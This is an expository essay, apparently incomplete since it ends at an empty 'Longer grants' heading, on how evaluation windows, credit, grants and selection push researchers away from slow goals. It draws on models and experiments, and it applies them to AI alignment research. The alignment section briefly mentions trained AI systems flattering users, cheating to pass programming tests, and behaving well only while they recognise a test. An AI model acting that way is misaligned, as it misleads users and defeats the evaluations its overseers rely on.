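# How social incentives and status affect the choice of slow research goals

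## Research goals, delayed feedback and the rewards of science

A research goal is a question or end to which a researcher commits for years, rather than a single paper or task. Employers, funders and colleagues watch which goals researchers choose, and they usually have to decide whether to give them jobs, money and esteem before anyone has reached the goal.

Suppose an American university hires two assistant professors of computer science at the same time and will review both in their third year. One works on raising the scores of image-recognition programs on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to compare programs. The other, a theorist, wants to explain why large neural networks give accurate answers on data they weren't trained on, and expects this to take ten years. By the review, the benchmark researcher has raised the score several times and has a paper for most of the improvements.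 The theorist has several failed proofs, a clearer idea of what would count as an answer, and perhaps one paper on a side issue.

Such reviews are common. Under the University of Illinois' 2025–26 rules, *Communication #13*, departments write an assessment in the spring of the third year of a professor's development and prospects of winning a permanent post. The evaluation window is the time before such a judgement. Three years is long enough for several rounds of benchmark work but too short to answer the theorist's question. A committee could still back the theorist, but it would have to judge the promise of the work, whereas it could judge the benchmark work by its results.

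Economists, sociologists and philosophers of science have long asked whether rewards of this kind draw researchers away from slow goals. This might not be bad, since researchers who get results every few months also find out about their mistakes that often.

### Delay, risk, novelty and legibility

The theorist's difficulty is delayed feedback, a long wait between doing the work and learning whether it succeeded or mattered. Complaints about overcautious science are more often about risk, which is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, or novelty, which is how far a project departs from earlier work. Legibility, a separate property, is how easily a given audience can see that a problem matters or that work on it has progressed.

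The Human Genome Project was slow but nearly certain to succeed. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) explain in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that the techniques available at its launch in 1990 were enough to guarantee that biologists would eventually read all 3 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of human DNA. Nobody knew whether they could do it in the planned 15 years, but they had a working draft within ten. Funders could follow progress throughout by counting the letters read so far, which shows that progress toward a distant goal can be easy to see.

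Research can be risky without being new, as in the career of the immunologist James Allison, another of Franzoni and Stephan's cases. In 1995 Allison understood that CTLA-4, a molecule on the surface of certain immune cells, damps the immune response, so blocking it might free the body to attack a cancer. Over the next decade, rival cancer vaccines achieved very little, and some antibodies meant to stimulate the immune system caused life-threatening reactions. Clinicians grew sceptical and drug companies lost interest. Allison stayed with the idea and worked with a small biotech company to turn it into a drug, which US regulators approved in 2011. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. When his persistence looked most reckless, the idea was about ten years old, and it was risky because other immune treatments had failed. Franzoni (2023) points out in *Funding risky research* that many risky lines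 of work are old and have many failures behind them.

Slowness, novelty, risk and obscurity can also occur separately. A survey that follows the same children into middle age, with much the same questionnaire each time, is slow but not novel. A programmer can try an untested change to a small neural network and see the result the same day. A late-stage trial of a cancer drug may well fail, but everyone can see its purpose. The first human heart transplant, in 1967, was highly novel, yet any newspaper reader could understand what the surgeons had done.

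In the 2025 essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and government policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while the problem was unsolved. Legibility depends on the audience, so a problem that is plain to specialists can be illegible to these decision-makers.

Most studies of scientific caution measure risk or novelty, and very few measure delay. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found that investigators with riskier grants won renewal markedly less often. Their four measures of risk were extreme outcomes, disruptiveness, departure from the investigator's own earlier work, and distance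 from what the rest of the field was doing. None of the four captures how long investigators waited for an answer. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, also studied risk. They had reviewers score mock proposals and found that a proposal's risks predicted the scores better than its strengths did.

Applying such results to slow goals requires an argument. The most direct one is that a short evaluation window makes delay risky for the researcher, even when it poses no risk to science as a whole. A professor who is certain to succeed in year ten, but whose contract ends in year seven, is risking their career. Another argument is that colleagues tend to be slow to recognise novel work. Neither argument applies to every slow project. Governments paid for the genome project for years, presumably in part because its progress was so easy to see, and we can learn little about a case like that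 from a penalty on risky or novel grants.

### Credit, jobs and grants

Academic researchers work largely for credit, the recognition of other researchers, because a fact about distant galaxies, unlike a patented drug, cannot be sold once it is published. Credit helps them get jobs, grants and influence. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) describes two steps in earning it. First, a scientist discloses a finding on a definite date. Other scientists then decide whether it is correct and interesting enough to build on. This second step, validation, brings promotion and money. It can take any length of time, and Vale and Hyman add that the most novel discoveries often wait longest for it.

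Researchers usually disclose their findings by publishing a paper in a journal. The journal's editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field and decides whether to publish it after considering their advice. This process is called peer review, and funders use a version of it too.

By custom, the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Michael Strevens defended this priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that a second success usually adds little for society, so rewarding only the first helps spread researchers efficiently across the available projects. Felipe Romero objected in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that this defence assumes first results can be trusted, and that the rule discourages researchers from repeating them to check.

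The penalty for being beaten to publication is smaller than scientists believe, at least in one field. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it hidden from rivals until around the date of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure without knowing of each other. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or 44 per cent of the combined total. The 822 scientists they surveyed in the field expected a loss of 59 per cent. Respondents also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, compared with an estimate of 3 per cent from the database. Researchers choose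 goals based on the risks they perceive, so the exaggerated fear may matter more than the true penalty. These results may not apply to other fields, because protein structures have one right answer and two papers on the same structure are closer substitutes than two papers on most other questions.

The priority rule has an uncertain effect on slow goals. A long project gives rivals more time to finish first, but a question that few people are willing to work on has few rivals. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) presents a model in which the most promising projects attract the most competitors.

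Credit for research affects a scientist's career through a small number of decisions, such as whether to grant tenure. A new professor in the United States normally starts on probation. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* limits this period to seven years, after which those who stay should have tenure. The AAUP defines tenure as an indefinite appointment that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances such as financial exigency. Universities divide the probationary period differently. Michigan State University's *Tenure clock timeline* gives an assistant professor four years, and three more only after a successful review. Someone who begins a ten-year project on the first day of a seven-year probation will have three years of work left when the probation ends.

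Tenure secures the post, but equipment and assistants often depend on grants. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that funding agencies ask several experts to score each proposal and typically decide on a simple average of the scores. It adds that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks, so an average that treats all disagreement as a lower score works against them. Grants last a few years, and a researcher who wants to continue must then apply for renewal and show what the money has produced. Tenured professors go through this as well, so tenure reduces the pressure of the evaluation window but doesn't remove it.

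Committees and agencies that cannot read everything rely on citations, which standard indicators count over two or three years. A journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its articles, covers only the first two years after publication. In VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed citations to more than a million papers from 2001 for 14 years. They scored each paper's novelty by whether its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. When citations were counted for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most-cited 1 per cent of their field. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their lead then grew.

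Wang, Veugelers and Stephan provide the best citation evidence linking novelty to delay. They measured the wait for recognition after a paper appears, so their evidence leaves out most of a theorist's wait, which comes before there is a paper to cite.

### Alignment research and the three ways of judging research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often many billions of them, until the outputs score well on some measure. This can produce habits that nobody wanted, such as flattering users or cheating to pass a programming test. Researchers can look for these faults in existing systems, change the training, and often learn fairly soon whether the faults have become rarer.

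Other alignment questions concern systems that do not exist yet. For example, researchers want to know how people could check the work of an AI that is better than every human expert at the task, and whether a safeguard that works now would still work on a system that can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They can experiment on weaker systems, but they do not know whether the results will carry over. They may not find out until years later, when someone builds such a system. If a safeguard fails then and people lose control of the system, they may have no chance to try another.

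In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, researchers try to improve a clearly defined quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Alignment has some of these quantities, such as the rate at which a model cheats or flatters. Evaluation is less clear-cut in most empirical science. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what to try next, and Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of reaching agreement because experiments and mathematics keep correcting them. He counts much of alignment research as this kind of "normal science", including experiments on current models. When people must judge conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor mathematics to check it against and can only think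 and argue about it. His examples from alignment include accounts of how an AI might become dangerous, overall safety strategies, and 2018 proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work. He cites the stubborn disagreements in philosophy and politics, though he grants that those fields have made progress. Some conceptual questions can also become testable. More capable AI systems, for example, have let researchers test ideas about deceptive systems that earlier writers could only debate.

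These classes do not correspond neatly to length of delay. An experiment that requires training several large models from scratch is normal science, but it may be slow and very expensive. A conceptual paper can take a month to write, and its readers may argue about it for decades. The theorist with the ten-year question has one advantage over the conceptual researcher, because a proof or a decisive experiment may eventually settle the question. A longer evaluation window would therefore help the theorist more than it would help someone whose work no available test can settle and who depends throughout on the opinion of colleagues. That difference underlies the charge of streetlighting, which is that alignment researchers choose problems because progress on them is easy to see.

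### Response and selection

Rewards can shape a field because researchers respond to them. A theorist with a review a year away might drop a ten-year question to work on a benchmark, or split the question into pieces that each yield a paper. Splitting the question may even improve the work, if the pieces are real steps towards the answer.

Selection can also move a field away from slow goals without any researcher changing goals. The university turns the theorist down and keeps the benchmark researcher, who goes on to train students. After a few rounds of hiring, fewer people in the field are inclined to choose slow goals. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe this kind of selection in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. It requires only that researchers differ in their habits, that those differences affect who gets a job, and that newcomers pick up habits from mentors and successful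 peers. The paper is about poor statistical methods, and its argument extends to goals only if students also pick up a supervisor's patience or impatience. That is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

Outside observers can't easily tell whether researchers are responding to incentives or being selected by them. Smaldino and McElreath cite Brischoux and Angelier's finding that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Candidates may have published more because they knew what the committees wanted, or the committees may have picked more prolific people from a pool that had changed little.

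The right remedy depends on whether incentives mainly change researchers' goals or select which researchers stay in the field. If they mainly change goals, a professor who gains tenure should feel freer to take up a slow question, and a longer grant should have an effect within a few years. If selection matters more, many of those who survive to tenure never wanted a slow question, and easing the pressure will change little until different people enter the field. Asking researchers whether pressure has changed their plans will not show which explanation is right, because the people whom selection removed are no longer there to ask.

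## Models of credit, risk and selection

Competition for credit can spread researchers over several approaches to a problem, including some that researchers who cared only about the truth would avoid. The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes this case with a fable in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A community of chemists wants to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays and work backwards from the pictures, or guess at the structure and build models. They all agree that X-rays give each of them the better chance, so they all use X-rays. Only model-building could have worked, so they never find the structure.

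Kitcher then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists want only the prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Crowding lowers that chance, so some chemists move to the less promising method until nobody can gain by switching.

Suppose there are 100 chemists and only one of the two methods can work. Using X-rays has at most a 60 per cent chance of success, and building models at most 30 per cent. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n users succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its maximum chance of success and k measures how quickly extra people help. If k is 0.2, twenty people bring either method within 2 per cent of its maximum. When all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. The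 first to switch to building models would have a chance of about 5 per cent, so each has a reason to switch. Kitcher shows that the switching stops when the share using the first method is close to p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Here that is 67 chemists using X-rays and 33 building models, each with about a 0.9 per cent chance of the prize. The community's chance of finding the structure has risen from 60 per cent to almost 90.

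Self-interest is less effective at spreading researchers across methods when one of the methods needs many people to make progress. In the second version of Kitcher's model, model-building needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and one person alone achieves almost nothing. The first chemist to leave X-rays would cut their own chance of the prize from 0.6 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so nobody leaves, even though everyone would be better off if a third of them did. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. If ten chemists switched together, each would have a chance of nearly 0.8 per cent, and others would then have a reason to follow. A slow goal may stay neglected for the same reason if it needs a team, special equipment and several trained students before anyone can make progress.

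In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens built on Kitcher's approach to defend the priority rule. He compared the rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. More scientists choose the project that is more likely to succeed under the priority rule than under Marge, and in Strevens's model this is closer to the best allocation for society.

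### What the chemists have to know

Both philosophers assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how likely it is to succeed with any given number. Kitcher defends this as an ordinary idealisation. Real scientists have a rough sense of when a method has too many people using it, or too few to get anywhere, and the model replaces these impressions with numbers.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much scientists' choice of project depends on knowing what their colleagues have chosen. They simulated 500 scientists who earned rewards under the Marge scheme and chose between two projects. The projects offered the same prize and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more scientists to reach that chance. With full information, most of the scientists worked on this harder project, where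 they did the most good. Muldoon and Weisberg then placed them at random on a map and limited how far each could see. At a range of 24 units, every scientist could see all the others. At 12 units most chose the easier project, and below seven units nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who could see only a few colleagues underestimated how crowded the easier project was, and so overestimated what they would add to it.

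Mistakes about the odds did less damage. Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists beliefs about each project's difficulty that were correct on average but varied from person to person. Between 1 and 12 per cent of them chose the wrong project. Too many chose the easier project in every run with 500 scientists, but in a community of 50, too many chose the harder one.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a new project has an objective probability of success. Its basic assumptions are either right or wrong, so a figure such as 25 per cent can only express how confident scientists are in it, and different scientists have no obvious reason to agree on the figure. This objection seems strongest for long, original projects, which have few precedents. Kitcher's appeal to rough impressions works better when scientists are choosing between two familiar techniques.

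Researchers competing for a discovery risk being beaten to it, but they may also make it first and not get the credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that Strevens treats prestige as something a whole community gives out, when in practice individual scientists credit whoever they associate with a discovery. For example, James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it in the same journal, yet social scientists call it the Schelling model. Rubin and Schneider think one reason is that Schelling went on to write an accessible book. In their model, unequal connections among scientists let prestige accumulate among those who are already well placed.

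Kitcher assumes that the ratio between the two methods' chances of success is the same over any period, and this is the simplification that matters most for slow goals. If X-rays are twice as likely as models to succeed within three years, they are also twice as likely to succeed within ten. Kitcher's model therefore excludes a method that looks worse over three years but better over ten. He shows that competition can lead people to choose an unpopular approach, but his argument doesn't cover an approach that is unpopular because it takes too long.

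### Measured and unmeasured work

Most researchers also divide their time among several tasks, some of which their employers can measure much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled how this affects pay. Suppose a worker earns s + αx, where s is a fixed salary, x is the measured result of one task and α is the bonus rate. A second task also matters to the employer but cannot be measured. Both tasks compete for the same hours and only the measured one earns a bonus, so a higher α draws time away from the other. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to set α at zero. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

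A hypothetical professor works 50 hours a week, split evenly between a benchmark and a theory because both are interesting. The department cares more about the theory but can count only the benchmark papers, so it starts paying a bonus for each one. The professor now spends 40 hours on the benchmark and ten on the theory. By the department's count, research has improved, even though the professor spends less than half as much time as before on the work the department values more.

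This argument depends on two conditions. People must be willing to do useful work without a bonus, which is plausible for researchers who chose their field out of curiosity. Work on one task must also make the other harder. If the benchmark experiments gave the professor ideas for the theory, a bonus for the experiments could help both. An employer might also avoid the conflict by giving the tasks to different people.

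A university can't solve the problem simply by paying a flat salary, because it controls only part of the reward. Papers also bring grants, outside job offers and the respect of colleagues elsewhere. A professor on a fixed salary still faces a high α if everyone else in the field judges researchers by how many papers they publish.

### Hidden effort and hidden risk

Employers who stop rewarding results have a different worry, that some people will do very little. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, ask how a community of scientists can encourage both hard work and risk-taking when it can observe neither. The "contract" in their model is the set of customs by which scientists reward one another's discoveries with jobs, money and prestige. Close colleagues may know who works hard, but careers depend largely on the wider community, whose members see a list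 of publications and not the hours worked or the risky projects that failed.

Each scientist in the model carries out one study and chooses its effort, e, and its risk, r, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Scientists dislike effort, but a risky study takes no more of it than a safe one. Riskier studies more often produce nothing publishable, but their publishable results are worth more on average. The scientists dislike uncertainty about their livelihood but don't mind scientific risk in itself.

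If the community could see both effort and risk, it would set a level for each and pay everyone who complied equally. A scientist who complied and found nothing would clearly have been unlucky. With their incomes safe, scientists would accept whatever level of risk produced the most science for the agreed effort. Gross and Bergstrom show that this is also true when the community can see effort but not risk, so hidden risk-taking does no harm by itself.

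The scientific community cannot observe how hard scientists work, so it cannot tell whether a scientist has published nothing because the project was bold or because the scientist was idle. It must reward a publication more than a blank record, because nobody would have a reason to work if rewards were equal. But any penalty that discourages idleness also falls on hard-working scientists whose bold projects failed. Scientists protect themselves by choosing projects that will probably yield a paper.

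The community could encourage risk again by rewarding major discoveries far more than minor ones, but that would leave many scientists with very little, however hard they had worked. Because the scientists who would bear this risk also make up the community, they settle for more even rewards and more cautious research.

Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example of this. A study with effort e and risk r yields a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and such a result is worth r on average, so the average output per scientist is er(1 − r). Output peaks at 0.25 when everyone makes a full effort and r is one half, so half of all studies fail. A scientist's wellbeing is the square root of their pay minus 0.1e², and total pay equals total output. If the community could see effort and risk, everyone could earn 0.25 and have a wellbeing of 0.4. When it can see neither, the customs that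 suit scientists best lead them to take less risk and work less hard, and output falls to about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum.

An imaginary planner who put discovery first could still get the full 0.25 by cutting the rewards for modest findings and raising those for major ones. Scientists would produce more and earn more on average than under their own customs, but they would be worse off because their income would be riskier. Before the cost of effort, wellbeing is the square root of income, so a certain income of 0.25 gives a wellbeing of 0.5. Even odds of earning 0.5 or nothing give the same average income, but an average wellbeing of only 0.35. Gross and Bergstrom doubt that such a planner could exist, because judging discoveries takes expert knowledge and the planner would have to rely on the scientists' own opinions.

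An agency may run a programme for risky research and still ask applicants what their last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom accept that asking this discourages risk, but think it may be a reasonable compromise for a community that can check only results.

The fall of nearly a fifth depends on the costs and preferences that Gross and Bergstrom chose for their example, so it is not an estimate for real science. They prove that hidden effort reduces risk-taking when effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. When effort also affects how good the result is, they rely on a second numerical example and cannot rule out exceptions. They also assume that all scientists are identical and that each does a single study. In practice, a researcher can keep a few safe projects alongside a risky one, or get something publishable out of a failure. Gustavo Manso had earlier studied a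 similar tension between effort and risk in executive pay.

Gross and Bergstrom write about risk, but a slow project creates the same confusion at a review. A theorist with no proof after three years may be idle, may have failed, or may be making good progress on something that takes ten. Their model also suggests that the community has no need to punish a lack of results when it can see the effort. They exclude space exploration and high-energy physics from the model because huge teams cannot hide how hard they are working. The Human Genome Project had a similar advantage because its progress was easy to count.

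### The length of the evaluation window

None of these models includes a review date. The following invented example adds one.

A researcher has to choose between two projects that would bring equal credit if they succeeded. The quick project has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and the researcher will know within a year whether it has. The slow project succeeds at a constant rate of 0.15 a year, so until it succeeds, the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is the same however long the researcher has been working on it. The chance that it has succeeded by year T is 1 − e^(−0.15T).

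| Year of the review | Chance of a result from the slow project | Chance of a result from the quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% |
| 3 | 36% | 60% |
| 6 | 59% | 60% |
| 7 | 65% | 60% |
| 10 | 78% | 60% |

A researcher who needs a result should choose the quick project if the review comes in year three and the slow one if it comes in year ten. The slow project becomes the better choice shortly after year six. Only the review date differs between the two cases; the projects, the credit and the researcher are the same. With unlimited time, the slow project is safer because it will succeed eventually, while the quick one fails four times in ten.

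More credit for the slow result could make up for a short window, but only for some people. If the slow result earned twice as much credit, its average return by year three would be 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the quick project. A researcher with a permanent post might then choose the slow project, but someone who would lose their job without a result would still be wise to choose the quick one.

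A longer window may also fail to help if the committee counts results. Suppose the researcher can start a new quick project every year, each with the same 60 per cent chance of success. That gives an average of 1.8 results by year three and six by year ten. To compete, the slow result would have to be worth about five quick ones at the earlier review and nearly eight at the later one, so postponing the review would make the slow project less attractive. A longer window helps when a committee wants one substantial result, or when good quick projects run out.

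The constant rate probably makes the slow project look better than it is, because it allows for a breakthrough in the first month. Many long projects need years of preparation before they can succeed. For example, a survey that follows children into middle age must run for decades before it can report on their middle age.

The date of the review also affects how well a committee can tell slow work from idleness. Suppose one in five of the people on slow projects does nothing and never gets a result. By year three, 64 per cent of the hard workers have no result either, so only 28 per cent of the people without a result are idle. By year ten, 53 per cent of the people without a result are idle. A committee that dismisses everyone without a result in year three will therefore dismiss mostly hard workers. It would make fewer of these mistakes if it waited until year ten, but it would pay the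 idle for seven more years. Reliable signs of progress would reduce both problems.

### Selection among laboratories

In all of these examples, researchers look at the rewards and choose. Smaldino and McElreath simulated their account of selection without that choice. The laboratories in their model never cheated or planned their careers, yet selection for high output led to worse methods and more false findings over time. Letting laboratories replicate one another's studies slowed the decline but did not stop it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has given an informal selection account of his field.

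In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2019) adapted the simulation to test whether selection also favours cautious research. Her model starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risky. In every round, a conservative laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of success, and a success earns one unit of credit. A risky laboratory succeeds much less often, but each success earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the run.

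Risky laboratories also differ in their success rates. O'Connor sets each rate by drawing a random number x between 0 and 1 and calculating cx² − 0.02, or zero if that is negative. The value of c ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, and higher values make risky work more promising. At c = 0.2, nearly a third of risky laboratories can never succeed, the average one succeeds in about 5 per cent of rounds, and the best in 18 per cent.

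After each round of research, one laboratory closes and another opens. The computer picks d laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another d, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory of its own type. A larger d means stronger competition, because only a laboratory that beats many others can found a new one. The last parameter, t, is the chance that a new risky laboratory inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a new one. Conservative laboratories always pass on their success rate. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of settings.

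Risky science did better than expected from its average returns. With c at 0.2, d at 10 and t at zero, the two types won equally often when a risky success earned 10 units, although risky laboratories then averaged only 0.5 units a round and conservative ones 0.8. When O'Connor raised the reward to nearly 16 units, which made the averages equal, risky science won every time, because risky laboratories have both the worst records and the best, and only the best records matter for founding new laboratories.

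In O'Connor's simulations, stiffer competition for academic jobs led selection to favor risky science, because a steady series of small successes is rarely enough when only the top record in a large group counts. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that such competition makes science more conservative, and O'Connor accepts that it may make individual scientists more careful. A reform could therefore push the choices of individual scientists in one direction and the make-up of the field in the other.

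Conservative science has an advantage when risky success is hard to pass on. O'Connor's example is an economist who builds models of how households bargain. A reasonably bright student can learn to build more of them, but a student of Einstein can't expect to repeat Einstein's success. In the model, t measures how well risky success passes on. With a risky success worth 7 units, conservative science usually took over when t was low, and risky science won more often as t rose. When t is low, a successful risky laboratory may still found new ones, but they do no better on average than any other risky laboratory, so the line soon dies out.

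Risky science therefore does best in O'Connor's model when its successes are very rewarding or fairly common, competition is fierce, and students can reproduce what their supervisors achieved. When t is high, the surviving risky laboratories descend from those with unusually good success rates, so their work is less risky than at the start. Under these conditions, a long research programme with methods that students can learn might do well, while an equally long one that depended on its founder's rare insight would be more likely to die out.

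O'Connor calls this a "how-possibly" explanation. She shows that selection could make a science more conservative without anyone choosing caution, but she did not take her success rates or the value of t from real laboratories, so her results can't be used to estimate how much of any field's caution comes from selection. The laboratories in her model never switch between risky and conservative work. She also measures success in credit, which may not match scientific progress.

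The model also has no early deadline. O'Connor notes that young researchers often have to publish quickly to get a job, which might favour dependable projects. Suppose every laboratory needed at least one success in its first three rounds to survive. A conservative laboratory would survive 99 per cent of the time, and a risky one with a 5 per cent chance of success in each round would survive 14 per cent of the time. Most risky laboratories would close before a large success could put them ahead of their rivals. A university that hires the candidate with the most impressive record may help risky science to spread, but if it first rejects everyone who has published nothing by year three, few people doing risky work will still be candidates.

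## Experiments on pay, grants and peer review

An employer who wants people to try uncertain ideas has to decide when to reward them and what to do when an idea fails. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, used a two-period model to find the cheapest pay scheme that encourages such attempts. In each period a worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown one, or shirk. The employer sees only whether the work succeeded. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a single success makes it the better choice for the second period. A worker who explores therefore tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the conventional one.

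In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) turned this model into a game about prospecting for gold. Mountain 1 yields 100 nuggets on half of all visits. In one version of the game, Mountain 2 has a 35 per cent chance of yielding 100 nuggets on every visit, and otherwise never yields anything. Over two visits, a prospector who stays on Mountain 1 averages 100 nuggets, while one who starts on Mountain 2 and moves to Mountain 1 only after finding nothing averages 102.5.

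| Results in the two periods | Chance if the prospector visits Mountain 1 twice | Chance if the prospector explores |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 35% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 32.5% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 32.5% |

An employer who cannot see where the prospectors go should not pay a bonus for early success, because early success is more common on Mountain 1. Manso's scheme pays workers for two successes in a row and for a failure followed by a success, but not for a success followed by a failure. The employer should pay for early failure itself only if it is better evidence of exploration than two successes are. In the gold game it is slightly worse evidence, because exploring makes an early failure 1.3 times as likely and two successes 1.4 times as likely.

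Prospectors in the game kept a tenth of the gold and paid a small cost for each visit, which was higher on Mountain 2. When they received a share of the gold from both periods, they could expect to make 9.5 nuggets by staying on Mountain 1 and 9.1 by exploring Mountain 2. When they received a share from only the second period, they could expect 5.6 nuggets from exploring and 4.75 from the best alternative. Thirty people played under each scheme. Nine started on Mountain 2 when they were paid for both periods, and 24 did so when they were paid for only the second. On a fixed wage, 25 of the 30 stayed at home.

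Late rewards lowered the employer's profit when the new idea was a poor one. When Mountain 2 had a 5 per cent chance of being rich, more than half of the prospectors with late rewards stayed at home in the first period. The employer's expected profit was 59 nuggets with late rewards, compared with 76 under ordinary performance pay. When the chance was 35 per cent, late rewards gave the employer the higher profit, 91 nuggets compared with 87.

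Manso also shows that the employer has to commit to the scheme in advance. A series of one-period contracts costs more and sometimes cannot get people to explore at all, because a bonus for early success encourages them to use the conventional method and a bonus for early failure encourages them to shirk. The threat of dismissal deters shirking, but it also pushes people towards whichever method is less likely to fail. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of a commitment that frees researchers to explore.

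Manso's theory requires feedback on early results, which slow goals often lack. He proves that an employer who wants exploration must let the worker know how the first period went, because otherwise the worker can't tell whether to continue or turn back. A prospector knows after one visit to Mountain 2 whether it is worth another, but three years without a proof are much weaker evidence. Suppose a theorist thinks an approach is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a 15 per cent chance of success each year. After three fruitless years, the theorist should still think there is a 38 per cent chance that the approach is sound. Forgiving early failure helps people who can fail quickly and change course, but the theorist needs a committee that will tolerate several years of not knowing whether the work has failed.

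### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso's main experiment used a longer and less predictable task. They recruited 379 people through a laboratory at Harvard Business School to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, in sessions of about an hour. Players chose a location, a colour, a price and the amounts of lemon and sugar, and they saw their profit after every period. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that had worked in the business district and admitted to never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but players who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices to earn as much as they would have with the old recipe.

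Players did not choose their pay scheme. Ederer and Manso assigned it at random.

| Pay scheme | Players | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Players at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal after period 10 for low profits | 71 | 47% | 45% |
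| The same, with dismissal and a payment to those dismissed | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Players with a share of all profits worked hard, but mostly at adjusting the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage were free to explore but did so less carefully than those with late rewards. In the fixed-wage group, 55 per cent kept a proper record of their choices and results, compared with 82 per cent in the late-reward group. The late-reward group also made the highest profits, at 111 francs a period in the game's currency, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the profit-share group.

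In the first ten periods, when their results earned them nothing, the late-reward players still spent longer on their decisions than players on a fixed wage, presumably because what they learned would earn them money later. Simpler theories of effort predict that people will idle through such periods. The result is somewhat reassuring for an employer who wants to stop rewarding early results but cannot watch people work.

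Players might also have taken a late-reward contract as a hint that there was something to find. To check, Ederer and Manso showed both contracts to another 70 players and had each roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got late rewards, 69 per cent finished at the school, compared with 39 per cent of those who got ordinary performance pay.

The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of late rewards. Players under this threat had the same contract, but their game ended after period 10 if they had made less than 800 francs, a target they could reach without leaving the business district. Of those who continued past period 10, 45 per cent finished at the school, hardly more than under ordinary performance pay. A university combines late rewards and early dismissal in a similar way when it promises great esteem for an eventual discovery but reviews its junior staff early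 on their output.

Paying dismissed players 250 francs seemed to undo part of the harm from the threat of dismissal, but the evidence for this is weaker. The final figures leave out dismissed players, who made up 18 per cent of the group without the payment and 27 per cent of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared locations after period 10, the harm from the threat was still clear, but the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

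Risk aversion mattered most where early failure was costly. More risk-averse players were less likely to find the school under ordinary performance pay and when they could be dismissed without a payment. Risk aversion had no clear effect among players with late rewards, or among those who would receive a payment if they lost their stand. Dismissing people early may therefore change the plans of a field's cautious members much more than those of its bold ones.

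Random assignment leaves little doubt that the pay schemes caused these differences. But the players earned about $24 each, learned the result of every choice within moments, and stood to lose only the second half of a game. The experiment is good evidence that an early cut-off can discourage people from exploring, though it cannot show how they would behave if a first result took years and a failure ended their careers.

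### Longer grants

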